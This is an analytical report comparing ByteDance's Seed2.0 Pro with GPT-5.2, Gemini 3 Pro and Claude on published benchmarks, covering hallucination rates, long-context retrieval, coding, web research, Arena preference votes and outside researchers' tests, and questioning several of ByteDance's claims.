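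| Model | Problems proved within eight attempts, % |
|---|---|
| Seed2.0 Pro | 35.5 |
| Seed2.0 Lite | 30.5 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 26.5 |
| Seed-Prover 1.5 | 26.5 |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2 | below 4.0 |

Seed2.0 Pro proved 71 problems and Gemini 3 Pro proved 53. The gap of 18 problems, or nine percentage points, is just under two standard errors, so it probably reflects a real advantage. ByteDance called Seed2.0 Pro's score a new state of the art among comparable general-purpose models, but Gemini 3 Pro is the only such model from another company in the table. The table has no score for GPT-5.2, which outscored Gemini 3 Pro on most of the mathematics tests above.

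## Factual knowledge, long texts, software work and web research

ByteDance Seed correctly said that Seed2.0 trails Claude in coding and Gemini in long-tail knowledge, but it left out other gaps. Seed2.0 Pro also trails GPT-5.2 in most coding tests, makes up more facts than its rivals, and is worse than GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro at keeping track of details in long texts. Web research is its strongest area outside images and video, and it beats both models on most tests there.

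### Obscure facts

| Test | What it covers | Seed2.0 Pro | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA Verified | Short questions about obscure facts | 36.0 | 36.8 | 72.1 |
| SuperGPQA | Specialist knowledge in 285 subjects | 68.7 | 67.9 | 73.8 |
| MMLU-Pro | Academic and professional subjects | 87.0 | 85.9 | 90.1 |
| LPFQA | Questions from professional forums | 52.6 | 54.4 | 51.2 |
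| Encyclo-K | Statements taken from specialist books | 65.7 | 61.0 | 64.9 |

SimpleQA Verified tests how well a model answers factual questions from memory. A typical question might be who won a minor scientific prize in a particular year. Gemini 3 Pro scores twice as high as Seed2.0 Pro, but GPT-5.2 does no better than Seed2.0 Pro, so ByteDance's claim of parity holds only against GPT-5.2.

Price doesn't explain the gap, because Gemini 3 Flash scores 65.4 and costs only slightly more than Seed2.0 Pro. Its price starts at $0.50 per million input tokens and is $3.00 per million output tokens.

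The gap on SuperGPQA is smaller but just as certain. The test has more than 26,000 questions, so Gemini 3 Pro's five-point lead is more than ten standard errors.

ByteDance argued that tests like SimpleQA reward knowledge of rare facts that are only occasionally useful at work. It designed LPFQA and Encyclo-K to measure the specialist knowledge professionals need, and Seed2.0 Pro scores slightly higher than Gemini 3 Pro on both. The argument is reasonable, since an engineer is more likely to ask about a material than about an obscure prize. But ByteDance chose what went into both tests, and it weakened its argument by writing elsewhere in the model card that "real user queries often probe obscure facts".

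### Made-up facts

A model that doesn't know something can say so or invent an answer. Researchers call the invented answers hallucinations. ByteDance's table has three tests of them, and Seed2.0 Pro comes last of the five large models on all three:

| Test | Seed2.0 Pro | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact-Objects | 92.9 | 99.2 | 98.1 |
| LongFact-Concepts | 92.8 | 99.7 | 98.5 |
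| FactScore | 71.2 | 91.9 | 92.6 |

In the standard version of FactScore, the model writes short biographies of real people. A program splits each biography into single claims, such as "she was born in Lyon" and "she studied chemistry", and checks every claim against Wikipedia. The score for one biography is

supported claims / all claims,

and the program averages this over all the biographies. A claim can fail because Wikipedia doesn't mention it, so an unsupported claim isn't always false.

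On average, about 29 percent of Seed2.0 Pro's claims lack support in Wikipedia, compared with 8 percent of GPT-5.2's and 7 percent of Gemini 3 Pro's. In a profile with 30 claims, that is eight or nine unsupported claims, against about two for either of the other models. The unsupported claims read like the others, so the user has to check all 30. If errors were independent, all five claims in a random sample would have support 18 percent of the time for Seed2.0 Pro (0.712^5) and 66 percent for GPT-5.2.

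A lack of knowledge can't fully explain Seed2.0 Pro's lower FactScore result. The smaller GPT-5 mini answers fewer obscure questions correctly, scoring only 26.0 on SimpleQA Verified, ten points below Seed2.0 Pro. Yet it makes far fewer unsupported claims, scoring 96.1 on FactScore, probably because it leaves out uncertain details or declines to write about people it has little information on. The standard scoring ignores refusals, so a model that often declines can still score very well. Some users would prefer a longer answer with a few mistakes to no answer, but a company that publishes or acts on the text usually wouldn't.

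ByteDance called the model's resistance to hallucination "competitive", which is hard to reconcile with three last-place results. The Decoder pointed out the poor hallucination scores at launch. ByteDance was more candid about a case study in which Seed2.0 Pro planned a computer simulation to find where cannabidiol, a compound from cannabis, attaches to a receptor in the brain. The plan was sensible overall, but the model invented details about the molecular structures and research papers it cited. ByteDance called this a "critical weakness" and advised checking such plans by hand.

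Giving a model a search tool can reduce factual errors. On a sample of real ChatGPT questions, OpenAI found errors in 12.0 percent of GPT-5.2's answers without search and 6.1 percent with it. OpenAI used other models to detect the errors, and they may have missed some. ByteDance published no such comparison for Seed2.0 Pro, but its good results in web research suggest that it would benefit too.

### Keeping track of long texts

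| Test | Seed2.0 Pro | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MRCR v2, eight needles | 54.0 | 89.4 | 79.7 | 56.2 |
| Graphwalks BFS | 68.9 | 98.0 | 79.9 | 92.0 |
| Graphwalks Parents | 97.6 | 99.7 | 99.7 | 96.2 |
| LongBench v2 | 63.8 | 63.2 | 67.4 | 65.0 |
| Frames | 84.5 | 84.0 | 81.9 | 84.7 |
| DeR² | 58.2 | 69.0 | 66.1 | 60.4 |

MRCR hides several identical requests, called needles, in a very long conversation full of similar ones. For example, a user might ask for a poem about penguins eight times and get a different poem each time, with hundreds of other requests in between. At the end, the model has to reproduce the sixth poem word for word, which requires it to find the penguin poems and keep track of their order.

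The score is the average similarity between the model's text and the correct text. A wrong poem still gets a small score for any characters it shares with the correct one, so Seed2.0 Pro probably retrieves the correct text less than 54 percent of the time.

The task gets harder as conversations get longer. In OpenAI's own tests, GPT-5.2 scored 98.2 on conversations of 4,000 to 8,000 tokens and 77.0 on those of 128,000 to 256,000. ByteDance reported only one score per model, so its table doesn't show whether Seed2.0 Pro does poorly at every length or only on the longest conversations.

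Graphwalks replaces the conversation with a long list of links between points, such as "A leads to C" and "C leads to F". In the Parents version, the model lists every point that leads directly to a given one, which takes a single search. In the BFS (breadth-first search) version, it starts at one point and follows the links for several steps. Each step depends on the one before, so missing an early link causes errors in the later steps. Seed2.0 Pro is nearly perfect on Parents but 29 points behind GPT-5.2 on BFS. It can find information in a long text but makes more mistakes when it has to combine many pieces.

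The weakness may come from training rather than a basic limit of ByteDance's models, since the cheaper Lite model scored 82.5 on BFS, well above Pro. The order on MRCR is just as odd, since the smallest model, Mini, scored 51.4 and Lite scored 33.6.

ByteDance said that these gaps have "limited impact on real-world user experience" and that other leading models have similar weaknesses. This is partly true. Few users need a model to find the sixth of eight poems about penguins, and the three models score close together on LongBench v2 and Frames, which have more natural questions. Claude Opus 4.5 scores almost as low as Seed2.0 Pro on MRCR, yet many companies use Claude for demanding work.

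But GPT-5.2 doesn't share the weakness, and ByteDance offered no user data to support its claim. ByteDance also wrote that the most common business uses of its models require handling long contexts and combining different sources. Many of those jobs resemble MRCR, which weakens the claim. For example, a lawyer may need the fourth version of a clause that the parties rewrote seven times, and a product team may need to know which of several similar complaints came first.

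DeR² is closer to this kind of work because it tests whether a model can pick out the useful parts of long, cluttered technical documents and reason from them. Seed2.0 Pro trails GPT-5.2 by 10.8 points and Gemini 3 Pro by 7.9, although members of the Seed team helped create the test. ByteDance listed this area as a priority for improvement. The gaps probably matter quite a lot in work with large files, but little in ordinary chat.

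### Software work

| Test | Seed2.0 Pro | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 76.5 | 80.0 | 76.2 | 80.9 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 46.9 | 55.6 | 49.7 | 55.4 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 55.8 | 62.4 | 56.9 | 60.2 |
| NL2Repo-Bench | 27.9 | 49.3 | 34.2 | 43.2 |
| SWE-Evo | 8.5 | 12.5 | 8.9 | 27.1 |
| SpreadsheetBench Verified | 79.1 | 69.9 | 70.8 | 78.6 |

The models look most alike on the best-known test, SWE-bench Verified, which has 500 problems from 12 open-source Python projects. The model gets a description of a problem, usually a bug, and the code from before a programmer fixed it. It must write its own fix without seeing the tests used to grade it. Some of those tests fail on the old code and should pass after the fix, and others check that the fix hasn't broken anything else.

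OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) appeared nine days after the Seed2.0 launch. OpenAI had helped create the benchmark but stopped reporting scores on it.

One was that the tests reject correct fixes. At least six engineers reviewed each of 138 problems that an earlier OpenAI model couldn't solve consistently, and they found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4 percent). In one case, the tests look for a function called "get_annotation", a name the problem description never mentions, so a correct solution that uses a different name would fail. The faulty problems make up about 16 percent of the full benchmark of 500, so a model that solved everything else would score about 84. The four models in the table score between 76 and 81, close enough to that limit that the benchmark has little room to show differences between them.

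The other reason was that some of the answers were in models' training data. OpenAI used GPT-5 to question versions of GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about the problems, and all three could reproduce specific details of some problems or fixes. Gemini 3 Flash reproduced parts of one fix when given only the problem's ID number. OpenAI didn't question any ByteDance model, so it is unclear whether Seed2.0 Pro was also trained on some of the answers.

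OpenAI had some incentive to drop a test that Claude was leading, but the evidence it gave also counts against its own model. Epoch AI, a research group that runs the test independently, also labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page.

At the time, OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead. It covers four programming languages, and OpenAI found fewer signs of memorized answers in it, though it called the test "not perfect". Seed2.0 Pro trails GPT-5.2 by 8.7 points on SWE-Bench Pro, or about three standard errors on the 731 public problems. GPT-5.2's score is OpenAI's published result at the highest reasoning effort. Gemini 3 Pro's lead of 2.8 points over Seed2.0 Pro could be due to chance. SWE-bench Verified therefore makes Seed2.0 Pro look closer to GPT-5.2 than it is.

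The differences grow when the job is larger. In NL2Repo-Bench, the model starts with an empty folder and a requirements document and has to build a complete Python library. ByteDance developed this benchmark, yet GPT-5.2 beats Seed2.0 Pro by 21.4 points. On a stricter score, Seed2.0 Pro gets 3.0, GPT-5.2 gets 8.0 and Gemini 3 Pro gets 4.0. ByteDance doesn't define the two scores clearly, but the first is presumably the average share of a project's tests that pass, and the second the share of projects that pass all their tests.

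ByteDance's case study of this test gives a more favorable impression. Seed2.0 Pro built a tool for managing program settings in 37 rounds of work, and the result passed all 22 tests, but the model had written those tests itself. The tool was also a copy of Python-Decouple, an open-source library that the model may well have seen in training.

In SWE-Evo, the model has to upgrade a large program to its next version, which professional programmers do all the time. It gets the release notes and must work out which files to change. The scores suggest that Seed2.0 Pro solved four of 47 tasks, GPT-5.2 six of 48 and Gemini 3 Pro four of 45. The three are effectively tied, and all nearly always fail. Claude Opus 4.5 apparently solved 13 of 48, so its lead over Seed2.0 Pro is about 2.4 standard errors and probably real.

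Most programmers who use ByteDance's models ask for smaller things, so the failures on huge projects might matter less. In the company's usage data, requests for front-end work (the part of a website or app that people see) far outnumber those for other kinds of development, and fixing bugs is the most common task. Seed2.0 Pro also does poorly in human evaluation of "vibe coding", or building software from plain-language requests. On ByteDance Seed's later results page, it scored 48.4, while two smaller rivals, GPT-5.4 Mini and Gemini 3 Flash, scored 57.4 and 56.9.

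Spreadsheet work is the exception, with Seed2.0 Pro about nine points ahead of GPT-5.2 and eight ahead of Gemini 3 Pro on SpreadsheetBench Verified. The cheaper Lite model scores higher still, at 82.3. ByteDance's models look like a good choice for an office that wants to clean up tables rather than write software.

### Searching the web

In a web research test, the model writes a search query, and an agent program runs it and sends back the results. The model may then open a page, search again or answer. On XBench, also a search test, Seed2.0 Pro made 48 tool calls for one question and more than 70 for another.

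The program affects the score in many ways. A better search engine finds pages that a worse one would miss. The program may cut long pages short and lose the answer, or limit the number of searches. When the search history gets too long for the model, the program has to delete or summarize parts of it. Some programs also let the model run code.

| Test | What it covers | Seed2.0 Pro | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Pro |
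|---|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp | Facts that are hard to find | 77.3 | 77.9 (65.3) | 59.2 |
| BrowseComp-zh | The same, in Chinese | 82.4 | 76.1 | 66.8 |
| HLE-text | Expert questions, with search | 54.2 | 45.5 | 46.9 |
| DeepSearchQA | Research questions with several steps | 77.4 | 71.3 (66.4) | 63.9 |
| WideSearch | Collecting many facts | 74.7 | 76.8 | 67.3 |
| FinSearchComp | Financial information | 70.2 | 73.8 | 52.7 |
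| ResearchRubrics | Written research reports | 50.7 | 42.3 | 37.7 |
| MM-BrowseComp | Web questions that involve images | 48.8 | 26.3 | 25.0 |

(As before, the numbers in parentheses are scores under aligned settings.)

The 77.9 on BrowseComp is a misplaced score that belongs to GPT-5.2 Pro. The 65.3 in parentheses is close to OpenAI's figure for the standard GPT-5.2, so Seed2.0 Pro actually leads that model by about 12 points. That gap is far too large to be due to chance on a test with more than 1,200 questions.

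Tools can raise a model's score on HLE (Humanity's Last Exam) considerably. On the text questions without tools, Seed2.0 Pro scores 32.4, GPT-5.2 scores 29.9 and Gemini 3 Pro scores 33.3. With search, Seed2.0 Pro gains 22 points and Gemini 3 Pro gains 14. GPT-5.2's 45.5 with search matches OpenAI's published score, which covers questions with images as well as text, so it isn't quite comparable with the other models' scores. Because the exam's questions and answers are online, an agent with search might also find an answer on a page about the test instead of working it out, unless the tester blocks those pages.

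ResearchRubrics asks the model to write a report on an open-ended question, and a grader checks the report against a list of criteria, such as whether it covers a particular risk or supports a claim with evidence. Seed2.0 Pro leads GPT-5.2 by 8.4 points. It also comes first on the two other report-writing tests in the table of agent results, though it leads GPT-5.2 by only 1.1 points on one of them, DeepResearchBench.

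Seed2.0 Pro's largest lead, 22 points, is on MM-BrowseComp, where the model has to understand pictures in the question or on the pages it finds. Members of the Seed team helped create this test, as they did WideSearch and FinSearchComp, but that doesn't seem to guarantee a win, because GPT-5.2 beats Seed2.0 Pro on the other two. The lead also fits with Seed2.0 Pro's strong results on recognizing what is in a picture.

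It is harder to tell how much of the lead in web research comes from the model rather than ByteDance's agent program. The table of agent results includes six scores under aligned settings, all for competitors, and each is 4.5 to 34.5 points lower than the main score beside it, though one of these differences is between two versions of GPT-5.2. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, drops from 43.9 to 29.5 on BrowseComp. If Seed2.0 Pro's scores fell by similar amounts in another company's program, its leads of six to nine points over GPT-5.2 could disappear, but its leads on BrowseComp and MM-BrowseComp would be more likely to remain.

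Testers can reduce this problem by running every model in the same agent program. *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update* (Willison, 2026) describes how the SWE-bench team did this with its own program instead of relying on companies' reports. Even then, a program may suit one model better than another.

Tests in which the model uses other tools are similarly sensitive. In τ²-bench, it plays a customer service agent who looks up orders or fixes phone problems while a simulated customer replies. Seed2.0 Pro has the highest score of the five large models for retail, 90.4, and the lowest for telecoms, 94.2. OpenAI added brief general advice to the telecoms instructions to improve GPT-5.2's performance, and the model scored 98.7.

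ByteDance's own results for this test also disagree with each other. In an automated analysis near the end of the model card, Seed2.0 Pro averaged 78.1 percent over 278 tasks, the size of the full benchmark (114 retail, 114 telecoms and 50 airline tasks). To get that average with the scores in the main table, the model would have had to fail about 87 percent of the airline tasks. It is more likely that the model version or settings differed.

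### ByteDance's in-house business tests

ByteDance also tested the models on tasks based on what its business customers do. These results need separate treatment because ByteDance wrote the questions, set the scoring rules and ran the tests.

| Test | Seed2.0 Pro | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering customers from reference material | 72.4 | 63.6 | 68.3 |
| Complex workflows | 64.7 | 45.0 | 69.2 |
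| School education | 62.8 | 61.6 | 59.4 |
| Text classification | 69.0 | 62.1 | 67.5 |
| Compositional tasks | 59.1 | 51.5 | 64.8 |

In the customer service test, the model has to answer from a company's knowledge base after a search has returned a lot of irrelevant material. Complex workflows require the model to follow long instructions exactly. The compositional tasks combine several requests, such as working out what a customer wants and extracting the product name and date. Counting the information extraction test from the section on documents, Seed2.0 Pro beats GPT-5.2 on all six tests and Gemini 3 Pro on four.

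ByteDance wrote that the model excels in scenarios "we explicitly optimize for", and named customer service, information extraction, recognizing what a user wants and school problems. It also described its evaluation framework as a guide for developing the models. Training a model for its customers' tasks is sensible, but it makes these scores a poor basis for comparison, because GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro were not given such training. The results are most relevant to companies in China with similar tasks, but even they would learn more by testing the models on their own documents.

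The choice of test also seems to matter for professional work in general, since each model leads on the test its own developer built. Seed2.0 Pro leads GPT-5.2 by 64.5 to 53.3 on ByteDance's XpertBench, while GPT-5.2 leads by 26.9 to 21.3 on a selection of tasks from OpenAI's GDPval.

WorldTravel is a set of 150 trip-planning tasks in which the model has to fit opening hours, ticket prices and travel times into one plan. In the text version, GPT-5.2 solved 32.7 percent of the tasks and Seed2.0 Pro solved 23.3 percent, a gap of 1.8 standard errors. Seed2.0 Pro did well with up to 15 constraints but failed much more often with more, because it didn't detect when fixing one conflict created another.

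Seed2.0 Pro also used far fewer output tokens, averaging 1,486 per task against GPT-5.2's 9,190. At the prices in the model card, that output costs about 0.35 cents for Seed2.0 Pro and 12.9 cents for GPT-5.2, which is more than 36 times as much. The saving on this test is larger than the tenfold saving ByteDance claims, but Seed2.0 Pro solves fewer of the problems.

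## Public preference votes on Arena

ByteDance also cited user votes on Arena as evidence that Seed2.0 works well for ordinary users, reporting sixth place in text and third in vision as of 16 February 2026. The vision rank is a useful check on the image benchmarks because ByteDance neither chose the questions nor graded the answers. But that rank is for a preview model with fewer than 1,500 votes, and Gemini 3 Pro ranked higher.

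### How votes become ratings

Researchers at UC Berkeley started the site in 2023 as Chatbot Arena and turned it into a company in 2025. They added images in June 2024. According to Gonzalez (2024), the vision leaderboard collected more than 17,000 votes in its first two weeks, in over 60 languages.

A user enters a question, with or without a picture, and two anonymous models answer it. The user votes for the better answer, and the site names the models only after the vote. Votes cast after the models are named don't count (Zhang, 2025, *LMArena*). According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), the site also discards votes if an answer revealed the model's identity, and votes from users with statistically unusual voting patterns.

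Arena turns the votes into ratings with a Bradley-Terry model, a standard method for ranking competitors from pairwise results. It finds the set of ratings that best fits all the votes. As with Codeforces ratings, if one model's rating is *d* points higher than another's, its expected share of the votes between them is

1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400)).

On 15 February, Gemini 3 Pro was 20 points ahead of ByteDance's model in vision. With that lead, voters would prefer Gemini 3 Pro's answer about 53 percent of the time (1 / (1 + 10^(−0.05)) ≈ 0.53). Even a model with a 100-point lead would win only 64 percent of votes.

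CryptoRank's *ByteDance’s Dola-Seed nearly erases Claude’s lead*, citing Stanford's 2026 AI Index, put Claude Opus 4.6 ahead of ByteDance's model by 39 points, or 2.7 percent. A 39-point lead means that Claude would win about 56 percent of votes between the two. The 2.7 percent is not meaningful, because only differences between ratings matter. If Arena added 1,000 points to every rating, the percentage would shrink, but each model would win as many votes as before.

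### The vision ratings

Arena (2026) published a vision leaderboard one day before the date ByteDance cited. The table below also has Arena's ratings for 20 February and 13 March. GPT-5.2's place is a likely match, based on its price and vote growth.

| Date | ByteDance's preview | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 February | 3rd, 1267 ± 16 (1,491 votes) | 1st, 1287 ± 9 (11,561 votes) | 5th, 1251 ± 12 (3,958 votes) |
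| 20 February | 4th, 1263 ± 16 (1,571 votes) | 1st, 1288 ± 8 (12,034 votes) | 7th, 1250 ± 11 (4,511 votes) |
| 13 March | 6th, 1254 ± 12 (3,076 votes) | 1st, 1288 ± 8 (13,037 votes) | 7th, 1252 ± 10 (6,292 votes) |

ByteDance reported the preview's rank correctly but left out the margin of error. Arena, which gives margins as 95 percent intervals, listed the preview's possible rank as first to ninth. The preview led GPT-5.2 by 16 points, less than the combined margin of √(16² + 12²) = 20 points, so the order of the two models was uncertain.

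By March, the preview was level with GPT-5.2 and 34 points behind Gemini 3 Pro. The margin of error on that gap is about 14 points, so Gemini 3 Pro's lead was almost certainly real. A 34-point lead corresponds to winning about 55 percent of votes between the two models.

The preview fell two places because two newly added models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and a newer version of GPT-5.2 for ordinary chat, ranked above it. It fell a third place because its rating dropped below that of an older Google model.

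### The text ratings

ByteDance gave no rating for its sixth place in text. Later leaderboards show how the three companies' models did over time:

| Date | ByteDance | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| About late March | 18th, 1462 ± 6 | 5th, 1486 ± 4 | 7th, 1482 ± 6 (chat version) |
| 8 April | 18th | 5th | 8th (chat version) |
| Mid-October | 67th, 1456 ± 3 | 20th, 1485 ± 4 | 101st, 1437 ± 4 (High) |

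The March figures are from CodeSOTA's *AI Text Arena*, and the April ranks are from MUFG's *Global AI LM Rankings in April 2026* (2026). The October figures are from Arena, and the models in them were identified by their order, prices and vote counts.

ByteDance's model fell from sixth to 18th place mostly because newer models joined the leaderboard. Nine of the 17 models above it in April had joined after 16 February, and without them it would have been ninth. Gemini 3 Pro's rating barely changed between April and October, but it fell from fifth to 20th because newer models overtook it.

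GPT-5.2's rank depends heavily on the version. The chat version, which OpenAI tuned for everyday ChatGPT conversations, ranked well above ByteDance's model in spring. GPT-5.2 High, the version in ByteDance's benchmark tables, ranked below ByteDance's model in April and trailed it by 19 points in October. The text votes therefore support ByteDance's claim to match GPT-5.2, at least for the version it tested. ByteDance's model trailed Gemini 3 Pro by 24 points in March and 29 in October, which means it would win about 46 percent of votes between the two.

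All three models are now far from the top. On 18 November, Arena ranked Gemini 3 Pro 24th and GPT-5.2 High 104th out of 422 models. In the last full week of November, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led with a score of 1527, and the highest-ranked Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3, was 22nd with 1488, according to IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026).

### Was the preview Seed2.0 Pro?

The model that ranked third in vision was called Dola-Seed-2.0-Preview. ByteDance described it in *Dola-Seed-2.0-Preview Model Release on Arena* (2026) as a general-purpose multimodal model and said it was "currently experimenting with this model before we finalize". The company didn't say whether the preview was a version of Pro, Lite or Mini. The launch post attributes the ranks to "Seed" without mentioning the preview or that it was unfinished.

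Oddly, ByteDance published that description on 16 February, two days after releasing Seed2.0 Pro. Either the preview differed from the model already on sale, or ByteDance was cautious and still called the same model a preview.

The preview was probably a version of Pro, since a company would normally enter its strongest model in a public ranking. When ByteDance tested the next generation in June, it did specify Pro, calling the model Seed-2.1-Pro-Preview in *Seed-2.1-Preview Model Release on Arena* (2026). The name "Dola" doesn't indicate a different model, because BytePlus, ByteDance's international business arm, launched Pro as Dola Seed 2.0 Pro, according to Kilo's *Dola Seed 2.0 Pro is Here*.

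But Arena treated the two as separate entries, adding the preview to the text and vision leaderboards on 15 February and dola-seed-2.0-pro to the text leaderboard on 6 April. The changelog doesn't record a vision entry for Pro, so it's unconfirmed whether ByteDance's third place in vision belongs to the model in its benchmark tables.

The text ratings are consistent with the preview and Pro being closely related. The preview scored 1462 in March, and ByteDance's October entry, probably Pro, scored 1456. But this is weak evidence, because models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Alibaba also scored 1456 in October.

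### Can a company pick its best result?

Developers can test unreleased models on Arena under anonymous names. According to Zhang, this helps them choose the best candidate from "dozens of internal options". Critics object that a company can try many versions and publish only the highest rating, which will be partly due to luck.

If a company tested ten equally good versions, each with a margin of ±16 points (a standard error of about eight), the highest rating would be about 12 points too high on average. For comparison, only 16 points separated third place from fifth in vision on 15 February.

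A company can also enter a version made to please voters. In April 2025, Meta got a high rank for Llama 4 with a version customized for human preference. Arena then updated its policies to prevent confusion over such versions (Willison, 2025). It also released the voting results so people could examine the answers.

Arena considers advance testing a benefit to its users, who get early access to new models. LMArena's *The first Chatbot Arena Leaderboard (May 2023)* (2025) reports more than 300 such tests. Since September 2025, Arena has marked the rating of an anonymously tested model as "preliminary" after its public release, until enough new votes come in. This should gradually remove the effect of a lucky start, but a company can still advertise the early rank.

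There is no evidence that ByteDance tested several versions of Seed2.0, but the model's vision rating fell as more votes came in. If the March rating is roughly an average over all the votes, the votes added after 15 February correspond to a rating of about 1242. This is 25 points, or a little over two standard errors, below the rating from the earlier votes. The drop could still be chance, especially since ByteDance had a reason to announce the result while it was good.

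### Style, voters and money

Voters may prefer an answer because it is long, confident or neatly formatted, even if it is wrong. Arena's main response is style control. The statistical model estimates how much features such as the difference in length between two answers affect the vote, and can then separate that effect from the ratings. *VisionArena* (Chou, 2025) found that style control makes a large difference for some models in vision. Arena publishes its ratings both with and without style control.

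In May 2026, Arena used the same method to correct two other biases in votes from a new type of battle, in which the site interrupts an ordinary chat to offer two competing answers. Users favored the answer on the left, and they also favored models from the company whose model had written the earlier replies.

Style control can correct only for features that Arena measures, so it can't correct for false statements that voters believed. This matters for Seed2.0 Pro, which made more unsupported claims than its rivals in ByteDance's own tests. A voter who asks about an unfamiliar person or object may well vote for the more detailed answer, even if the model made up some of the details.

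GPT-5.2 shows how much votes and benchmarks can differ. On the March vision leaderboard, the chat version scored 1278 and the reasoning version, which matches GPT-5.2's standard listing, scored 1252. Both cost the same, but OpenAI recommended the reasoning version for difficult work. The chat version was newer and may have been better in some ways, so style isn't the only possible explanation for its higher score.

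The voters are also people who chose to visit a site for comparing AI models. Zhang lists researchers, students, software developers and machine-learning engineers among them. Arena has responded by publishing separate rankings for expert questions and for fields such as law, medicine and business. LMArena (2025) also released 140,000 text conversations, so outsiders can check what people ask. These steps help readers understand who votes, but the voters still don't represent ByteDance's business customers.

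Arena also has a commercial interest, because it earns money from the companies it ranks. Zhang reports that critics have accused it of favoring leading developers in choosing which models to show. Arena says it is neutral. More votes make a rating more precise but not necessarily higher, although developers can learn more about voters' preferences from more conversations.

### What a vision rank adds to the benchmarks

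Arena's users supply their own pictures and questions. Chou's list of common topics includes AI art, license plates, rice leaf diseases and Arabic text. Developers can't train a model on the answers to questions that people haven't asked yet, so leaked test data are much less of a problem than with public benchmarks. Users also read the whole answer, while many image benchmarks check only a letter or a number.

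ByteDance does worse in the Arena votes than in its own image table, where Seed2.0 Pro beats each rival on most tests. On Arena, the preview clearly trailed Gemini 3 Pro and was soon level with GPT-5.2. If the preview was close to Pro, then Pro's higher benchmark scores didn't mean that these users preferred its answers.

The benchmark results could still be right. Suppose one model is correct and its rival wrong on 10 percent of users' questions, and their answers are equally good on the rest. If voters always noticed the errors, the better model would win 55 percent of votes, a lead of about 35 points. If they noticed only half of the errors, it would win 52.5 percent, a lead of about 17 points, which a modest advantage in style could cancel out.

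Arena's overall vision rating also combines every kind of question. It doesn't show whether a model is better at counting, reading a chart or judging depth, and a user who asks for a caption may not test any of these skills. A company choosing a model to read invoices would learn little from a third place in this rating, because voters could easily prefer a well-written answer that contains a wrong digit.

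## Tests by outside researchers

Outside researchers have tested Seed2.0 Pro on tasks with known answers, where a wrong answer can't win just because it reads well, as it can on Arena. ByteDance didn't choose the tasks or run the models. Gemini 3 Pro scored higher than Seed2.0 Pro on all three of these tests that included both models: the video test Video-MME v2, the document test MDPBench, and a June 2026 test of picture descriptions.

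There is less evidence about GPT-5.2. Of those three tests, only MDPBench has a score for it, and Seed2.0 Pro scored 5.6 points higher. The studies of pictures, medicine and law below used the older GPT-5 or the newer GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, so they are only indirect evidence on ByteDance's claim to match GPT-5.2.

### Why the date of a test matters

If researchers write a test after a company has released a model, the company can't have trained that model on the answers. With older tests, even a small leak can matter. Suppose a model has memorized the answers to a share *c* of the questions and would get a share *p* of the others right. Its score is then

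*c* + (1 − *c*)*p*.

A model that would otherwise score 70 percent scores 73 percent if it has memorized a tenth of the answers. Three extra points would change the winner in many rows of ByteDance's image table. If every model has memorized the same tenth, the order stays the same but the gaps shrink by a tenth.

*LiveK12Bench* (Wang, Yin and colleagues, 2026) uses new exams to try to avoid testing models on questions they trained on. Its 2,114 questions in mathematics, physics, chemistry and biology come from 200 Chinese high school exam papers published in 2026. The questions are in two batches, from March and May, so the versions of Seed2.0 Pro, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro in ByteDance's tables came out too early to have trained on them. The researchers plan to keep adding new exam papers, because any fixed set will eventually end up in some model's training data.

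LiveK12Bench also shows how much a score can depend on the grading. GPT-5 scored 79 out of 100 under ordinary grading and 53 when the grader also considered its reasoning and how efficiently it reached the answer. In the hardest format, a model gets images of whole exam pages and a question number, and has to find the question and its diagram itself. Most of the image tests in ByteDance's table don't require this.

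However, a recently published test may still use old questions. The picture test below came out four months after Seed2.0 Pro but uses images from older public benchmarks, and the legal study from April 2026 uses two benchmarks that predate the model.

### Describing a whole picture

*PerceptionRubrics* (Wei, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tested 25 models by having them describe 1,038 detailed pictures, including street scenes, charts, forms and software screens. The models had to notice everything important without being told what to look for, whereas most visual benchmarks use one short question about a picture.

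Another language model checks each description against a list of about ten facts. On average, four are essential and six are details that models often miss or get wrong. If the description fails on any essential fact, it scores zero. Otherwise, its score is the share of the details that it gets right. For example, a description with all four essential facts and three of the six details scores 0.5.

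This rule magnifies small differences in accuracy. If a model gets each essential fact right 95 percent of the time and its errors are independent, it gets all four right on about 81 percent of pictures (0.95^4). At 90 percent accuracy, that falls to about 66 percent.

| Type of picture | Seed2.0 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5.4 | Seed1.8 | Seed2.0 Lite |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural scenes | 75.7 | 76.7 | 60.4 | 70.6 | 79.2 |
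| Science and expert images | 71.7 | 77.8 | 68.5 | 55.4 | 80.9 |
| Art, culture and design | 65.6 | 71.5 | 47.7 | 53.3 | 72.6 |
| Documents | 65.0 | 68.4 | 55.2 | 58.8 | 73.6 |
| Puzzles | 62.4 | 63.7 | 59.3 | 41.3 | 61.5 |
| Charts and tables | 56.4 | 74.5 | 70.6 | 51.7 | 72.6 |
| Software screens | 48.2 | 57.6 | 62.6 | 50.3 | 59.1 |
| Overall | 61.4 | 68.8 | 60.8 | 54.3 | 70.1 |

Gemini 3 Pro beats Seed2.0 Pro on every type of picture. Its overall lead of 7.4 points is about 3.5 standard errors, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. By contrast, Seed2.0 Pro beat Gemini 3 Pro on four of the five perception tests in ByteDance's own results. Both results could be right, because a model can answer questions about single details well and still leave important things out of a full description, or add things that aren't there.

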